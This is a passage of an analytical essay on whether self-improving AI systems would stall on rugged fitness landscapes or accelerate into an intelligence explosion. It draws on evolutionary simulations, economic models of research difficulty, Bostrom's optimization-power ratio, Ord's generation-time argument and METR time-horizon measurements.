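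With the best fixed mutation rate, fitness ended at about 10^14.5 times the ancestor's (about 48 doublings). With evolving rates, it ended at about 10^4.6 times (15 doublings) when the rates started high and about 10^1.2 times (4 doublings) when they started low. The evolved rates were still too low when Clune and colleagues changed the ancestor, the environment and how the rate mutated.

This happened because selection acts on short-term fitness. Most mutations are harmful, so a high mutation rate does damage in every generation, while its benefits come later and less often. The lowest rate gave the highest fitness before generation 50, and the rate that was best in the long run took the lead only after about 230 generations. When programs with that rate competed against otherwise identical programs that never mutated, the non-mutating programs took over in all 50 runs, in fewer than 40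 generations, even though they could no longer improve.

To find out whether ruggedness was responsible, Clune and colleagues built a much simpler landscape on which they could add a valley of any width. With no valley or a narrow one, populations evolved nearly the best mutation rate. As the valley widened, the best rate rose but the rate that evolved fell. The decline reinforces itself because programs that mutate less take longer to cross the valley, which leaves more time for programs with even lower rates to displace them.

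A further test supports this explanation. On a landscape with a valley three changes wide, programs with the best rate competed against programs with a quarter of that rate, and took over completely in 149 of 250 runs. When one of the programs with the best rate started on the far side of the valley, which removed the wait for a good mutation, they took over in 242 runs.

The result implies that a self-improving system will favor cautious search methods if it scores them by the average quality of the variants they produce in the short term. It will favor them most strongly where bolder methods are most needed. But part of this problem is specific to populations, since failed variants can't displace a version that a developer has saved.

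### Learning which parts belong together

A mutation rate is a single number, so it can't represent which parts of a design should change together. In *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory*, Kounios, Clune and colleagues (2016) therefore let selection shape a network of interactions between genes.

The model has 100 genes that determine 100 traits. Each gene has a starting level of activity, and a table of connection strengths specifies how much each gene raises or lowers each other gene's activity. The genes influence one another for ten rounds, and their final activity levels are the traits. When all connections are zero, each gene controls one trait, as in an ordinary NK model. Once connections exist, a mutation in one gene can change many traits in a coordinated way.

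Fitness depends on pairs of traits. In one version, the traits are pixels, and fitness increases with each pair of neighbouring pixels that match or differ as they do in a picture of concentric squares. Of the 2^100 possible images, only the picture and its negative get every pair right. Ordinary climbers get stuck on images whose patches are each correct but don't match where they meet.

Each episode of evolution began with random starting levels for the genes, which then evolved for 5,000 generations. Selection then made a small adjustment to the connections, which carried over to the next episode. After 1,600 episodes, Kounios and colleagues froze the connections and tested 1,000 new random starts, all of which reached the best image. With one gene per trait, none of 1,000 attempts did. The random starting designs were about equally fit under both maps, so the connections had improved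 the designs' evolvability rather than their initial fitness.

A connection that strengthens a combination of traits in the current design makes that design slightly fitter at once, and selection favours the connection for this immediate benefit, not for its future usefulness. The connection also makes the same combination more likely to appear after later mutations. Over many episodes, the climber visits many peaks, and connections that suit only one of them cancel out while connections that suit most of them build up. Local peaks share features because they all result from the same interactions between pairs of traits, so the accumulated connections can favour a better peak that no climber has visited.

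If a pair of traits has the right relation at 60% of local peaks, and the peaks are independent samples, the majority among 100 peaks is right about 97% of the time. If the figure is 51%, reaching 95% reliability takes almost 7,000 peaks. On a fully random landscape it would be 50%, and averaging over more peaks would not help.

The improvement was smaller when Kounios and colleagues chose the interactions at random, so that no design could satisfy them all. Climbers with the evolved connections reached higher fitness on average, but mostly by finding more reliably the same best peaks that some ordinary climbers had found. Keeping the best result from 1,000 ordinary climbs would have worked about as well. The evolved map made a real difference to what climbers could find on the picture landscape, where every interaction agrees with a hidden pattern.

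The experimenters also supplied the conditions for learning by moving the population to a new random start after each climb and making the connections change more slowly than the genes. A system that always continues from its current design reaches only one peak and learns only to reproduce it. The 1,600 episodes took 8 million generations, which is worthwhile only if the resulting map stays useful for long enough afterwards.

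Some evidence from real proteins suggests that selection for present performance can increase evolvability. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers put a yellow fluorescent protein under strong selection and then selected for a new colour. Proteins with a history of strong selection folded more reliably, so they tolerated more mutations and reached the new colour sooner.

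### A network that reshapes its own search

Kounios and colleagues based their model on earlier work with neural networks. *Optimisation in 'Self-modelling' Complex Adaptive Systems* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2011) describes networks whose connections change in response to the states they settle into. *The Effect of Hebbian Learning on Optimisation in Hopfield Networks* (Watson, Buckley and Mills, 2009) had already described the method in detail.

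A Hopfield network consists of units that are each on or off, with connections that favour agreement or disagreement between pairs of units. The network changes one unit at a time, whenever that increases the total weight of satisfied connections, until no single change helps. It is therefore a hill climber that stops at local peaks. Watson and colleagues restarted it many times from random states. After each climb, they slightly strengthened the connections between units that had ended in the same state and weakened the others, a rule known as *Hebbian learning*. They always judged the results by the original connections.

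One test used 100 units in 20 modules of five, with strong connections within modules and weak ones between them. All the connections favoured agreement, so the best states have every unit on or every unit off. But a climber stops once the units within each module agree, because changing any single unit would make it disagree with the other four in its module. This gives 2^20, or about a million, local peaks, and when the connections between modules are very weak, a random start is about equally likely to lead to any of them.

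With connections of intermediate strength, the learning network found a best state about 100 times sooner than the ordinary one. It picked up the slight tendency of modules to agree at the peaks it visited, and strengthened that tendency until whole modules changed together. It was not just remembering a good state it had seen, because an ordinary network would have had only about a 1% chance of visiting a best state even once in the time the learning network needed.

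The method failed when learning was too fast. In one illustrative run on a different landscape, doubling the learning rate made the network settle permanently on a suboptimal state. The learned connections eventually overpower the original ones and leave only one state, along with its mirror image, where the network can settle, so an early mistake becomes permanent. An ordinary network would have kept visiting different peaks. A searcher that changes how it searches can therefore cause itself to stall.

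The advantage also disappeared when the connections between modules were very weak, because the tendency to agree was then too slight to detect in a reasonable number of climbs. This mattered little, since the best states were then hardly better than the rest. Watson and colleagues say that their method is not a general-purpose optimizer. Later researchers call it the self-optimization model. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks designed to solve propositional satisfiability problems* (2023) applies it to logic puzzles and likewise reports that it improves the search under certain conditions.

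### The landscape of search methods

All of these systems face the objection that searching for better search methods is itself a search, on a second landscape that may be as rugged as the first. Each point on this landscape is a search method, its neighbours are the methods one modification away, and its fitness is how well it finds improvements. If the system escapes by also improving how it modifies its methods, that search has a third landscape, and so on.

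A program that rewrites its own search method is still a program. Its starting code and the test results it receives determine everything it does, including every rewrite. Any limit that applies to all programs therefore applies to it too, including the limit on how quickly a program that can only test designs can find local peaks.

But that limit applies to the worst landscapes, and we can infer little from it about landscapes on which a system might learn something. The regress also doesn't show that a system gets stuck on every level at once. A system on a local peak could still be able to reach a better search method, and once it adopts that method, its position may no longer be a local peak.

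The more practical difficulty is that a better search method usually brings no immediate gain. Rewiring the third switch leaves design 111's fitness at 0.70, so a climber that accepts only changes that raise fitness will reject it. Similarly, a developer who keeps only edits that raise a benchmark score will reject the shared format file. A climber that accepts neutral changes could adopt the new wiring by chance, but could just as easily lose it before using it.

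Testing search methods directly takes many trials. If the current method produces an improvement in 1% of trials and a proposed method does so in 1.5%, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 7,700 trials of each. The current method would find about 77 improvements in that many trials. The trials aren't wasted if their improvements can be kept. But the chance of success usually falls as a design gets better, so both methods have to start from comparable designs.

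Short tests take less computation, but they led the populations in Avida to the wrong mutation rates. Any test that ended before generation 50 would have favored the lowest rate, and repeating it would not have changed the result.

### Selecting for later progress

The reply to this objection is that selection can be made to depend on later progress. A modest way to do this is to count what a design leads to as part of its score. Bull (2016), in *The Evolution of Sex through the Baldwin Effect*, tried this on NK landscapes as a model of learning during an organism's lifetime. A climber makes one random change, tries one or more further changes on top of it, and averages the fitness of the two resulting designs. If the average beats its current score, the climber keeps the first change and records the average as its new score.

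In the three-part example, a climber at 111 that tries 110 (0.63) and then looks ahead to 100 (0.83) gets an average of 0.73. This is higher than 0.70, so it steps into the valley at 110. From there, an ordinary change can take it to the top, but only if it goes back to plain scoring. If it kept using averages, it would stay at 110, because no average on this landscape is higher than 0.73.

Bull simulated 100 runs for each setting, with 20 parts and climbers that looked ahead by up to seven further changes. On the smooth landscape, looking ahead never helped, and with seven changes it did harm. Once each part depended on six or more others, every amount of looking ahead that Bull tested helped. In Avida, by contrast, ruggedness made selection favor worse search methods. The difference is that Bull's climbers get credit for a possible improvement before they have made it.

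A longer test measures what a design's descendants achieve. Andreas Wagner (2022) wrote that there was little experimental evidence of selection for evolvability itself. *Experimental evolution of evolvability*, by Barnett, Meister and Rainey, has since provided some from a three-year experiment with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*. The experiment required lineages of bacteria to switch repeatedly between two forms, one that produces cellulose and one that doesn't. Each switch needed a new mutation within a few days. A lineage that failed went extinct, and a copy of a surviving lineage took its place.

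In one of four populations, a stretch of seven DNA letters became repeated in a regulatory gene of the surviving lineage. Cells often gain or lose a copy of such a repeat by accident, which can turn the gene off or back on. The mutation rate at this spot rose about 10,000-fold but stayed the same in the rest of the genome. As these mutations became common, extinctions fell from 26% of lineages per switch to 10%.

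Two other populations evolved mutation rates about 300 and 350 times as high across the whole genome, and the fourth died out after 48 switches. If failed lineages had not been replaced, all four populations would have gone extinct early. High mutation rates could persist here, unlike in Avida, because a lineage that didn't mutate in time was eliminated before it could benefit from a low mutation rate.

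The experiment is good evidence that tests of later success can select for evolvability, but the changes the bacteria faced were predictable. They alternated between the same two forms 80 times, and the winning lineage evolved a quick way to return to states it had already visited, which is different from finding a higher peak. Lineages with this switch were also more likely to acquire other helpful mutations, which suggests some wider benefit.

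How far a searcher should change its methods also depends on how the landscape will change. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* reports that in Earl and Deem's model of protein evolution, selection favoured larger moves when the landscape shifted faster or further. A method that has worked well through ten years of slow change could be the wrong one once change becomes rapid.

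An AI developer has more control over the test than any of these experimenters had. The developer can keep several versions of an agent, let each produce successors for a while, and then choose among the original versions by how good their successors are. Some of the AI agents described in a later section work roughly this way. A developer can also sometimes see that a change will help later without testing it. The programmer who moves the data format into a shared file knows why this will make later edits easier, whereas in these experiments helpful changes could be found only by trial and error.

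### When premise S4 fails

S4 fails for a system if becoming more capable gives it moves that fit the structure of its landscape and it keeps those moves long enough to use them. The ability to rewrite everything about itself is not enough to make S4 false.

The landscape therefore needs a structure the system can learn. Interactions between pairs or small groups of parts provide one, because they give many peaks similar features. On a fully random landscape, the system can't learn anything about other peaks from the ones it has visited, so S4 remains nearly true however much the system changes its methods.

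The system also needs varied experience. It may learn less about the landscape from a thousand improvements to one design than from a hundred climbs from different starting points. The representation must be able to store what the system learns. A table of connections can do this, and a program that rewrites its own editing tools presumably can too, but a mutation rate can't.

Finally, the system has to favor search methods that give better results later. This can happen without foresight, as in the simulations by Kounios and colleagues, where a connection that helped immediately also happened to help later. When immediate and later benefits don't coincide, as in Avida, the system needs either a reliable prediction or a test that lasts longer than the usual wait for an improvement. If improvements arrive about once a year, each such test takes more than a year, so a system that has already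 slowed down has the most difficulty finding out how to speed up.

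## Returns to intelligence and the condition for acceleration

A system that learns better ways to search can leave peaks where a simpler hill climber would get stuck. Premise A1 of the argument for acceleration, that each gain makes the system better at finding the next, can therefore be true. Premise A2 says that this improvement outpaces the rising difficulty of the search. A2 doesn't follow from A1, because a searcher may become twice as good at a task that has become ten times as hard. The debate about A2 concerns *returns to intelligence*, meaning how much further progress a given gain in the searcher's ability produces.

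### Evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky looks for evidence in human evolution. Human brains are about four times as large as those of chimpanzees and use roughly 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation let a brain do the same work with less energy. If extra thinking had been worth little to our ancestors, selection would have favored using less energy, and brains would have shrunk. They grew instead, so better mental algorithms must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. In landscape terms, this is epistasis that helps the search, because one improvement raises the value of another.

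The fossil record shows no obvious slowdown either. About 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from us. Yudkowsky concedes that these are just named fossils and that the two intervals may not contain equal gains. Genetics also gives a reason to doubt a slowdown, because a mutation that raises fitness by a small fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population. A mutation with a 1% advantage spreads about once in 50 times, and one with a 0.01% advantage about once in 5,000. If improvements to the brain had become much weaker as brains got better, their evolution would have nearly stopped.

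This evidence bears on only one half of A2. Mutation doesn't get better at improving brains as brains improve, so human evolution indicates how fast difficulty rises for a searcher of roughly constant ability. Difficulty apparently rose little between apes and humans. But selection for intelligence probably intensified as our ancestors began to rely on it to compete, which could hide some increase in difficulty. Some of the gains may also have come from events that can happen only once, such as acquiring language.

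A selection effect also applies, since only planets where intelligence evolved have observers. Yudkowsky compares this to lockpickers who have five hours to open five locks that each take much longer than that on average. The few who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock, even if one is ten times as hard as another. A very hard step in our past could therefore look easy. The same reasoning implies that hard steps should be spread evenly over the Earth's history, so the few million years since *Australopithecus* are too short to plausibly include one. A hard step could still have occurred earlier, before the first mice.

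Yudkowsky expects engineers to search the same landscape more easily than evolution did. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are useless, whereas an engineer can imagine the whole wheel at once. The engineer therefore has a larger move set, which matches the earlier result that a searcher able to change several parts together can cross valleys that stop a climber. This implies that an engineer's difficulty curve lies below evolution's, but not that the two curves have the same shape.

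### Proportional gains and Bostrom's ratio

The proportionality thesis requires that gains in intelligence don't shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but thinks a 10% gain is likely to lead to a next gain of well over 10%. His main argument compares Alan Turing with an average person. The difference in their design ability was relatively small, but Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important. The example shows that returns were large when nobody had yet designed a computer, but it provides little evidence about the returns once many people have done so.

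Chalmers also answers the worry about local peaks by arguing that the space of possible minds has so many dimensions that a climber can probably find a way up, and that a designer can use "hill-leaping" to reach a favourable area some distance away. The models support the second reply better than the first. A fully random landscape with 96 parts has about 8 × 10^26 peaks despite its many dimensions. Hill-leaping works, but only if the designer has some idea where the favourable areas are.

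The philosopher Nick Bostrom put both halves of A2 into one ratio, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, restates:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

*Optimization power* is the effort put into improving the system, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is how strongly the system resists improvement. A1 implies that optimization power grows as the system improves, and A2 implies that it grows faster than recalcitrance.

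Bostrom thinks recalcitrance could be low when machines reach human level. Suppose an AI has one subsystem with specialized tricks and another that reasons generally, and always uses the better answer. While the general subsystem is weaker, improving it does not improve the AI's overall performance, and progress seems to have stopped. Once it overtakes the other, the same effort produces rapid gains. A search on a neutral network follows the same pattern, with a long plateau and then a sudden jump.

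Bostrom's most explosive case assumes that the intelligence of AI systems has been doubling every 18 months. If a constant human effort produced those doublings, recalcitrance must have fallen in inverse proportion to intelligence. If the system then supplies the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence, effort rises while recalcitrance falls. The rate of change is then proportional to the square of intelligence, and the formula gives infinite intelligence in finite time. A *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad reports the objection that hardware improvements have produced smaller and smaller gains in intelligence over the past fifty years, so recalcitrance has probably been rising.

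Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, shows how much depends on this. If optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the two increases cancel and growth is merely linear. (Benthall says that Bostrom overlooks rising recalcitrance, which is wrong. Bostrom's book says that people often make the easiest improvements first.)

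Benthall also argues that recalcitrance must eventually become infinite for prediction, an important part of intelligence. A system's predictions can't be better than perfectly accurate, it can't compute them faster than its hardware allows, and it can't improve its starting assumptions by reasoning without data. The remaining way to improve is to gather more data, which requires interacting with the world. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't estimate how far above present systems they are. If a limit were a million times higher than today's best system, there would be plenty of room for acceleration before reaching it.

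### The case for diminishing returns

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, who created the Keras software library for machine learning, argues that self-improvement would taper off. He bases this on a simulated scientific field with 100 possible discoveries. Each has a random value and takes a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and make the most valuable set of discoveries that effort allows. On average, the first researcher collects 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246.

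Chollet calls this an exponential decline and applies it to an AI that rewrites itself after every discovery. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next but is worth less than the one before by a constant factor. The total value of the discoveries is then finite, so the AI's speed levels off while its discoveries keep shrinking, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. Chollet allows that progress might be exponential at first.

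However, the simulated figures fall more slowly than an exponential decline, which would give the third researcher about 120 points instead of 246. They fit much better with a rule that total value grows with the square root of total effort. This rule gives about 816, 338 and 260 points for the first three researchers, and it should hold until researchers have collected roughly two thirds of the field's value. If an AI's speed is proportional to its total knowledge, that knowledge grows at a constant rate under this rule. Chollet's simulation therefore supports steady progress through most of a field, followed by slower progress as the field runs out.

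In a 2017 essay, Chollet argued from observation instead of a model. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes the essay's conclusion that bottlenecks and diminishing returns keep self-improving systems from exponential progress, so their improvement is "linear or sigmoidal". (A sigmoidal curve is S-shaped, rising quickly and then levelling off.) *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites programs that play the board game Go. Their ability rose very fast, which is good evidence that progress in one area can be rapid. But the programs did not redesign themselves, so they provide no evidence about whether the gains from self-improvement would outweigh the effort it takes.

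Other critics compare growth in computing inputs with gains in performance. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but nobody thinks computers became 33 million times as intelligent. The *Summary* also cites a study by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in hardware gave only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. A blog post from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) reports that the Elo ratings of chess programs rose almost linearly for more than 30 years, while both hardware and algorithms improved exponentially.

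The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the straight line depends on the scale. Elo is logarithmic. A lead of 100 points means that the stronger player should win about 64% of the time, or 1.8 times as often as they lose, and each further 100 points multiplies those odds by 1.8. The same chess programs therefore improved linearly in Elo and exponentially in their odds against a fixed opponent. A2 depends on how much faster a better system finds the next improvement, which neither scale can measure here because chess programs don't design chess programs.

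In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared the number of researchers in a field with its rate of progress. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had at the start. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth at the same rate.

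These figures show that difficulty rises, but at very different rates. The chip data cover about 21 doublings, so the effort per doubling increased by only about 14% each time. US productivity takes 35 to 47 years to double if it grows by 1.5% to 2% a year, and the required effort rises by a factor of six to twelve in that time. A self-improving system that worked 20% faster after each doubling would outpace the rising difficulty if its problem resembled chip design, but would fall far behind if it resembled economic growth.

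The chip figure probably understates the difficulty because it counts researchers and not their tools. Chip designers in 2014 had far better computers than those in 1971, partly thanks to earlier chip designers. This feedback may hide some of the increase in difficulty. It is a form of A1 that operated among people long before AI systems did research.

### A race between difficulty and speed

The NK model allows a direct comparison between difficulty and speed. By the halving rule, a searcher that draws designs at random needs about twice as many trials for each improvement as for the one before. Suppose each improvement also multiplies the number of trials the searcher can run per month by *s*. The wait for an improvement then changes by a factor of 2/*s* each time. The table shows the waits in months if the first improvement takes a year. The numbers are an invented illustration and don't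 describe any real system. (In the last column, a tenth of the time for each trial is at first a test that can't be sped up.)

| Improvement | s = 1.5 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 3, fixed test time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 21 | 12 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 28 | 12 | 3.6 | 12.8 |
| 5 | 38 | 12 | 2.4 | 21.3 |
| 6 | 51 | 12 | 1.6 | 39.8 |

A1 is true in every column, since each improvement makes the searcher faster. At *s* = 1.5 the search slows down anyway, because 50% more speed can't make up for twice as many trials. At *s* = 2 the pace is steady. At *s* = 3 each wait is two thirds as long as the one before, and the waits add up to

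12 × (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 + …) = 36 months

or three times the first wait. On paper, infinitely many improvements happen within three years. A2 is true only in this column. (The halving rule is an approximation. The exact count of records implies that the number of trials grows by a factor of about 2.7 per improvement, so the searcher would need *s* above 2.7 to accelerate.)

The last column shows what happens when each test takes a fixed time, as in Luuk's simulation. At first most of each trial is thinking, which speeds up, so the waits get shorter. But the number of tests keeps doubling, and after three improvements the tests take up most of the time. The waits then grow by a factor that approaches 2, however large *s* is. A searcher with unlimited laboratories could run all the tests at once. Each wait would then fall to the length of a single test and stay there, so the pace would stop increasing.

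If none of the moves available to a system would improve it, searching faster doesn't help. Whether search speed grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements therefore matters only while an improving move is available.

It is also doubtful that *s* could stay at 3. Twenty improvements at that rate would make the searcher about 3.5 billion times as fast. On a fully random landscape with 96 parts, the best of a million designs scores only about 0.04 higher than the best of 1,000. To keep up with the difficulty between those two points, a searcher would have to become a thousand times as fast from that small gain. That may be possible if fitness is a measure like an Elo rating, which rises slowly while its effects grow quickly, but nothing in the landscape guarantees it. If the searcher's speed were proportional to its fitness, *s* would be close to 1, and the waits would roughly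 double.

### Technologies whose components depend on one another

Blind search over whole designs is the least favourable case. In *Role of design complexity in technology improvement* (2011), McNerney and colleagues derived how fast a technology improves when each change affects only some of its components. In their model, each component has its own cost, and the aim is to lower the total. An inventor changes a component at random, which gives new random costs to that component and all those that depend on it. The inventor keeps the change if the combined cost of these components falls.

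Suppose each cluster contains *d* components, and new costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For one component, a random replacement is cheaper than a current cost of 0.1 in one try out of ten. For a cluster, all the new costs have to be low at once, so the chance of beating a low total *c* is proportional to *c*^*d*. Each halving of the cost makes success 2^*d* times less likely. After *t* attempts, the cost of the technology is therefore roughly proportional to

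t^(−1/d)

| Components per cluster (d) | Cost reduction when total attempts double | Growth in attempts from one halving to the next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 2 times |
| 2 | 29% | 4 times |
| 3 | 21% | 8 times |
| 5 | 13% | 32 times |
| 10 | 7% | 1,024 times |

The costs of many real technologies follow a power law of this kind, falling by a constant percentage each time experience with the technology doubles. The full model also has a parameter for how hard it is to find a better version of a single component, which the table sets to 1. The same curve can result from a few components that are hard to improve or from many that are easy to improve, so we can't infer from a cost curve alone how many components depend on one another.

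If components differ in how many others they affect, the ones that improve most slowly eventually limit the progress of the whole. Suppose most parts of a program can change freely, but one can change only together with nine others. That part soon accounts for most of the total cost, and the program then improves as slowly as one in which every cluster has ten components. McNerney and colleagues found that a few such bottlenecks make progress irregular, with long periods of no improvement between large gains. Redesigning the program to remove one bottleneck could therefore speed up progress more than a much faster search would.

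Unlike in the NK model, a component in this model can always receive a new random cost, even if it has been in the same state before. No design is a local peak, so improvement slows but never stops. Greater interdependence makes further improvement get harder more quickly instead of creating more local peaks.

If each halving of cost multiplies the speed of the search by *s*, the halvings come faster and faster only if *s* is greater than 2^*d*. When an AI system halves its own running cost, a company with a fixed budget for AI researchers can run twice as many copies, so *s* is at most 2. The pace is then at best steady with *d* = 1, and it slows down with any larger *d*. To accelerate, the system would also have to choose its changes better, or make its components easier to improve or less dependent on one another. Improvement isn't always as hard as the model implies. In the chip industry,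 each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the last, compared with at least 100% more in the table.

### Generation time

Economists usually write the race as an equation for the level of technology, A. In a model by Charles Jones, which Ord takes as a starting point, A grows at a rate proportional to

L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so with λ = 0.5, doubling the speed of research takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A is their efficiency, then L is proportional to A, and the rate at which A increases becomes proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the effective research effort by 2^λ and the effort needed for the next doubling by 2^β. Each doubling therefore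 takes less time than the last if λ is greater than β.

λ could easily exceed the β of about 0.2 implied by the chip data, but it can't exceed the β of roughly 3 implied by the figures for the US economy. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research. The conclusion depends on whether AI software is more like chips than like the economy as a whole, and on whether it stays that way as the easy improvements run out.

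In equations of this form, faster-than-exponential growth always reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is an artefact of treating the feedback as continuous. In practice, an AI system has to finish designing and training its successor before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the *generation time*.

Suppose A grows at a yearly rate equal to its square. If A starts at 2 and the feedback is continuous, it becomes infinite after half a year. If each round takes a year and adds the square of the current value, A goes from 2 to 6, then to 42, then to 1,806. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after any number of rounds. If every round takes at least some minimum time, A cannot become infinite in finite time, whatever rule sets the size of the gains.

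An asymptote requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time, so the generation times must shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite. The sum is finite if the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, but it grows without limit if the round takes 1/*n* years. The size of the gains matters much less. With the shorter rounds, A reaches infinity even if the *n*th round adds only 1/*n*, whereas with the longer rounds, A stays finite even if each round multiplies it by 2^A.

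The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the classic case in 1985. If AI researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers, and then run twice as fast themselves, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the whole series four years. In terms of the race above, difficulty stays constant and *s* is 2. If each doubling also required 14% more work than the last, as in the chip data, the series would take about 4.7 years, so rising difficulty of that size barely matters. A minimum generation time matters much more, because a new chip takes months to manufacture however fast its designers think.

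Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile shows how much generation time can matter. In the first pile, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average. About 0.6% of the neutrons came from slow decays, and the reaction needed these to keep going, so it doubled only every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that if all the neutrons had appeared promptly, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same multiplication factor.

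For AI, Ord lists feedback loops that take decades (a new method of making chips), months (a better way of training models) and seconds (a better scaffold). The shortest loops change only a small part of the system, so they are likely to run out of improvements soon unless the longer loops also run. Ord therefore thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle into a faster exponential once the generation time reached its minimum, and later level off near some ceiling. Under this account, A2 is true for a limited period.

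While growth was under way, it would be hard to tell which kind it was. If a system's monthly growth rate rose from 10% to 20% and then 30%, this would look like the approach to a vertical asymptote under many models. But if the pattern continued, the system would grow roughly as e^(0.05*t*²), where *t* is the time in months, and would never reach an asymptote. Growth can also be dangerous without accelerating. If AI researchers made progress ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of change.

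### The measured pace

The best-known measurements come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In early 2025, it estimated that they had doubled about every seven months over the previous six years. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

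AI progress has therefore accelerated on this measure even on a logarithmic scale, where a constant doubling time is a steady pace. Getting from 27 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes a little over six doublings, or just under two years if the current trend continues. The figures show no sign of a stall and would be hard to reconcile with a slowdown that began before 2026.

The time horizon is a limited indicator of an intelligence explosion. Ord compares it to the average time a machine runs between failures. A system that made no mistakes on this kind of task would have an infinite time horizon but could still lack creativity or the ability to learn on the job. The measure also tracks the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how fast it works, so a longer horizon does not necessarily shorten the generation time.

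Even a perfect measure of ability would not establish A2, because people also improve AI. Companies have been hiring researchers and buying computers at a rapidly growing rate. Suppose that each gain takes twice as much research as the last, and that people and their computers double the total amount of research every six months without any help from AI. Gains then arrive every six months. If investment grows faster, the gains come faster too. This looks like successful self-improvement, but A1 is false throughout, and once investment levels off, each gain takes twice as long as the one before. Chollet explains the history of science the same way, as steady progress sustained by exponentially growing resources.

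In practice, AI systems already do part of the research. The doubling time may have shortened because of their contribution or because spending has grown. Separating the two effects would require knowing how fast AI would improve with the number of people and computers held constant, and whether each gain would still take less time than the last. If it did, A2 would hold at least for that period. If each gain took longer, the present pace would depend on investment that can't grow exponentially forever.

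Forecasters who see the same trend disagree about how far it will go. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. A simple extrapolation of METR's trend reaches year-long tasks before 2029, so Erdil's forecast fits the trend only if progress slows or if software tasks of that length leave out much of what experts do. Both are possible. A doubling time measured over a year or two can't rule out a slowdown, and Ord's analysis implies that no measurement over a limited period could.

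## What self-improving AI systems have shown so far

Since 2025, several research groups have built AI agents that rewrite their own code, and have tested the resulting versions. These experiments can show how an individual system moves through its space of designs, which the overall pace of AI cannot. They bear on the first two premises of the stalling argument, that the space of designs is rugged (S1) and that the system moves by small changes and keeps a change only if it helps at once (S2).

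### Weights and code

An AI agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which developers improve in different ways. They train the model by gradient descent, which changes all its weights at once in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In 2018, two research groups found that a curved path usually connects neural networks trained separately on the same task. The error stays nearly as low along this path as at its ends, but rises steeply along the straight line between them. Solutions that look like separate peaks can therefore lie on one large ridge, like a neutral network. This finding weakens S1 for weights, but a ridge between equally good networks may not lead to a better one.

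A scaffold is program text with no gradient to follow, so a searcher has to write new versions and test them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped such searches in *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*. A language model repeatedly wrote new algorithms from existing ones for six tasks, including the travelling salesman problem. Each run kept a population of 20 algorithms and tested up to 2,000. The landscapes were rugged, with many local optima, especially on packing and routing problems.

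These local optima tended to have similar fitness. On most packing and routing tasks, about 80% of the algorithms scored in the best fifth of the range, though a few very bad algorithms may have stretched the range. By contrast, on a task that required a formula for bacterial growth, 98% of the candidates were far from the best one, because a small change to a formula often changes its predictions greatly.

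The evidence for S1 is weaker than it sounds, because two algorithms counted as neighbours only if the model had written one from the other. On the travelling salesman problem, an algorithm had two to five recorded neighbours on average, out of the huge number of edits a model could make. If one edit in ten would improve an algorithm that has three recorded neighbours, there is a 73% chance that none of the three is better, and the algorithm then looks like a local peak even though better edits exist. The similar fitness of the optima matters more for the stalling argument, because if nearly all peaks are about equally good, premise S3 is false however many peaks there are.

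### The edits a language model makes

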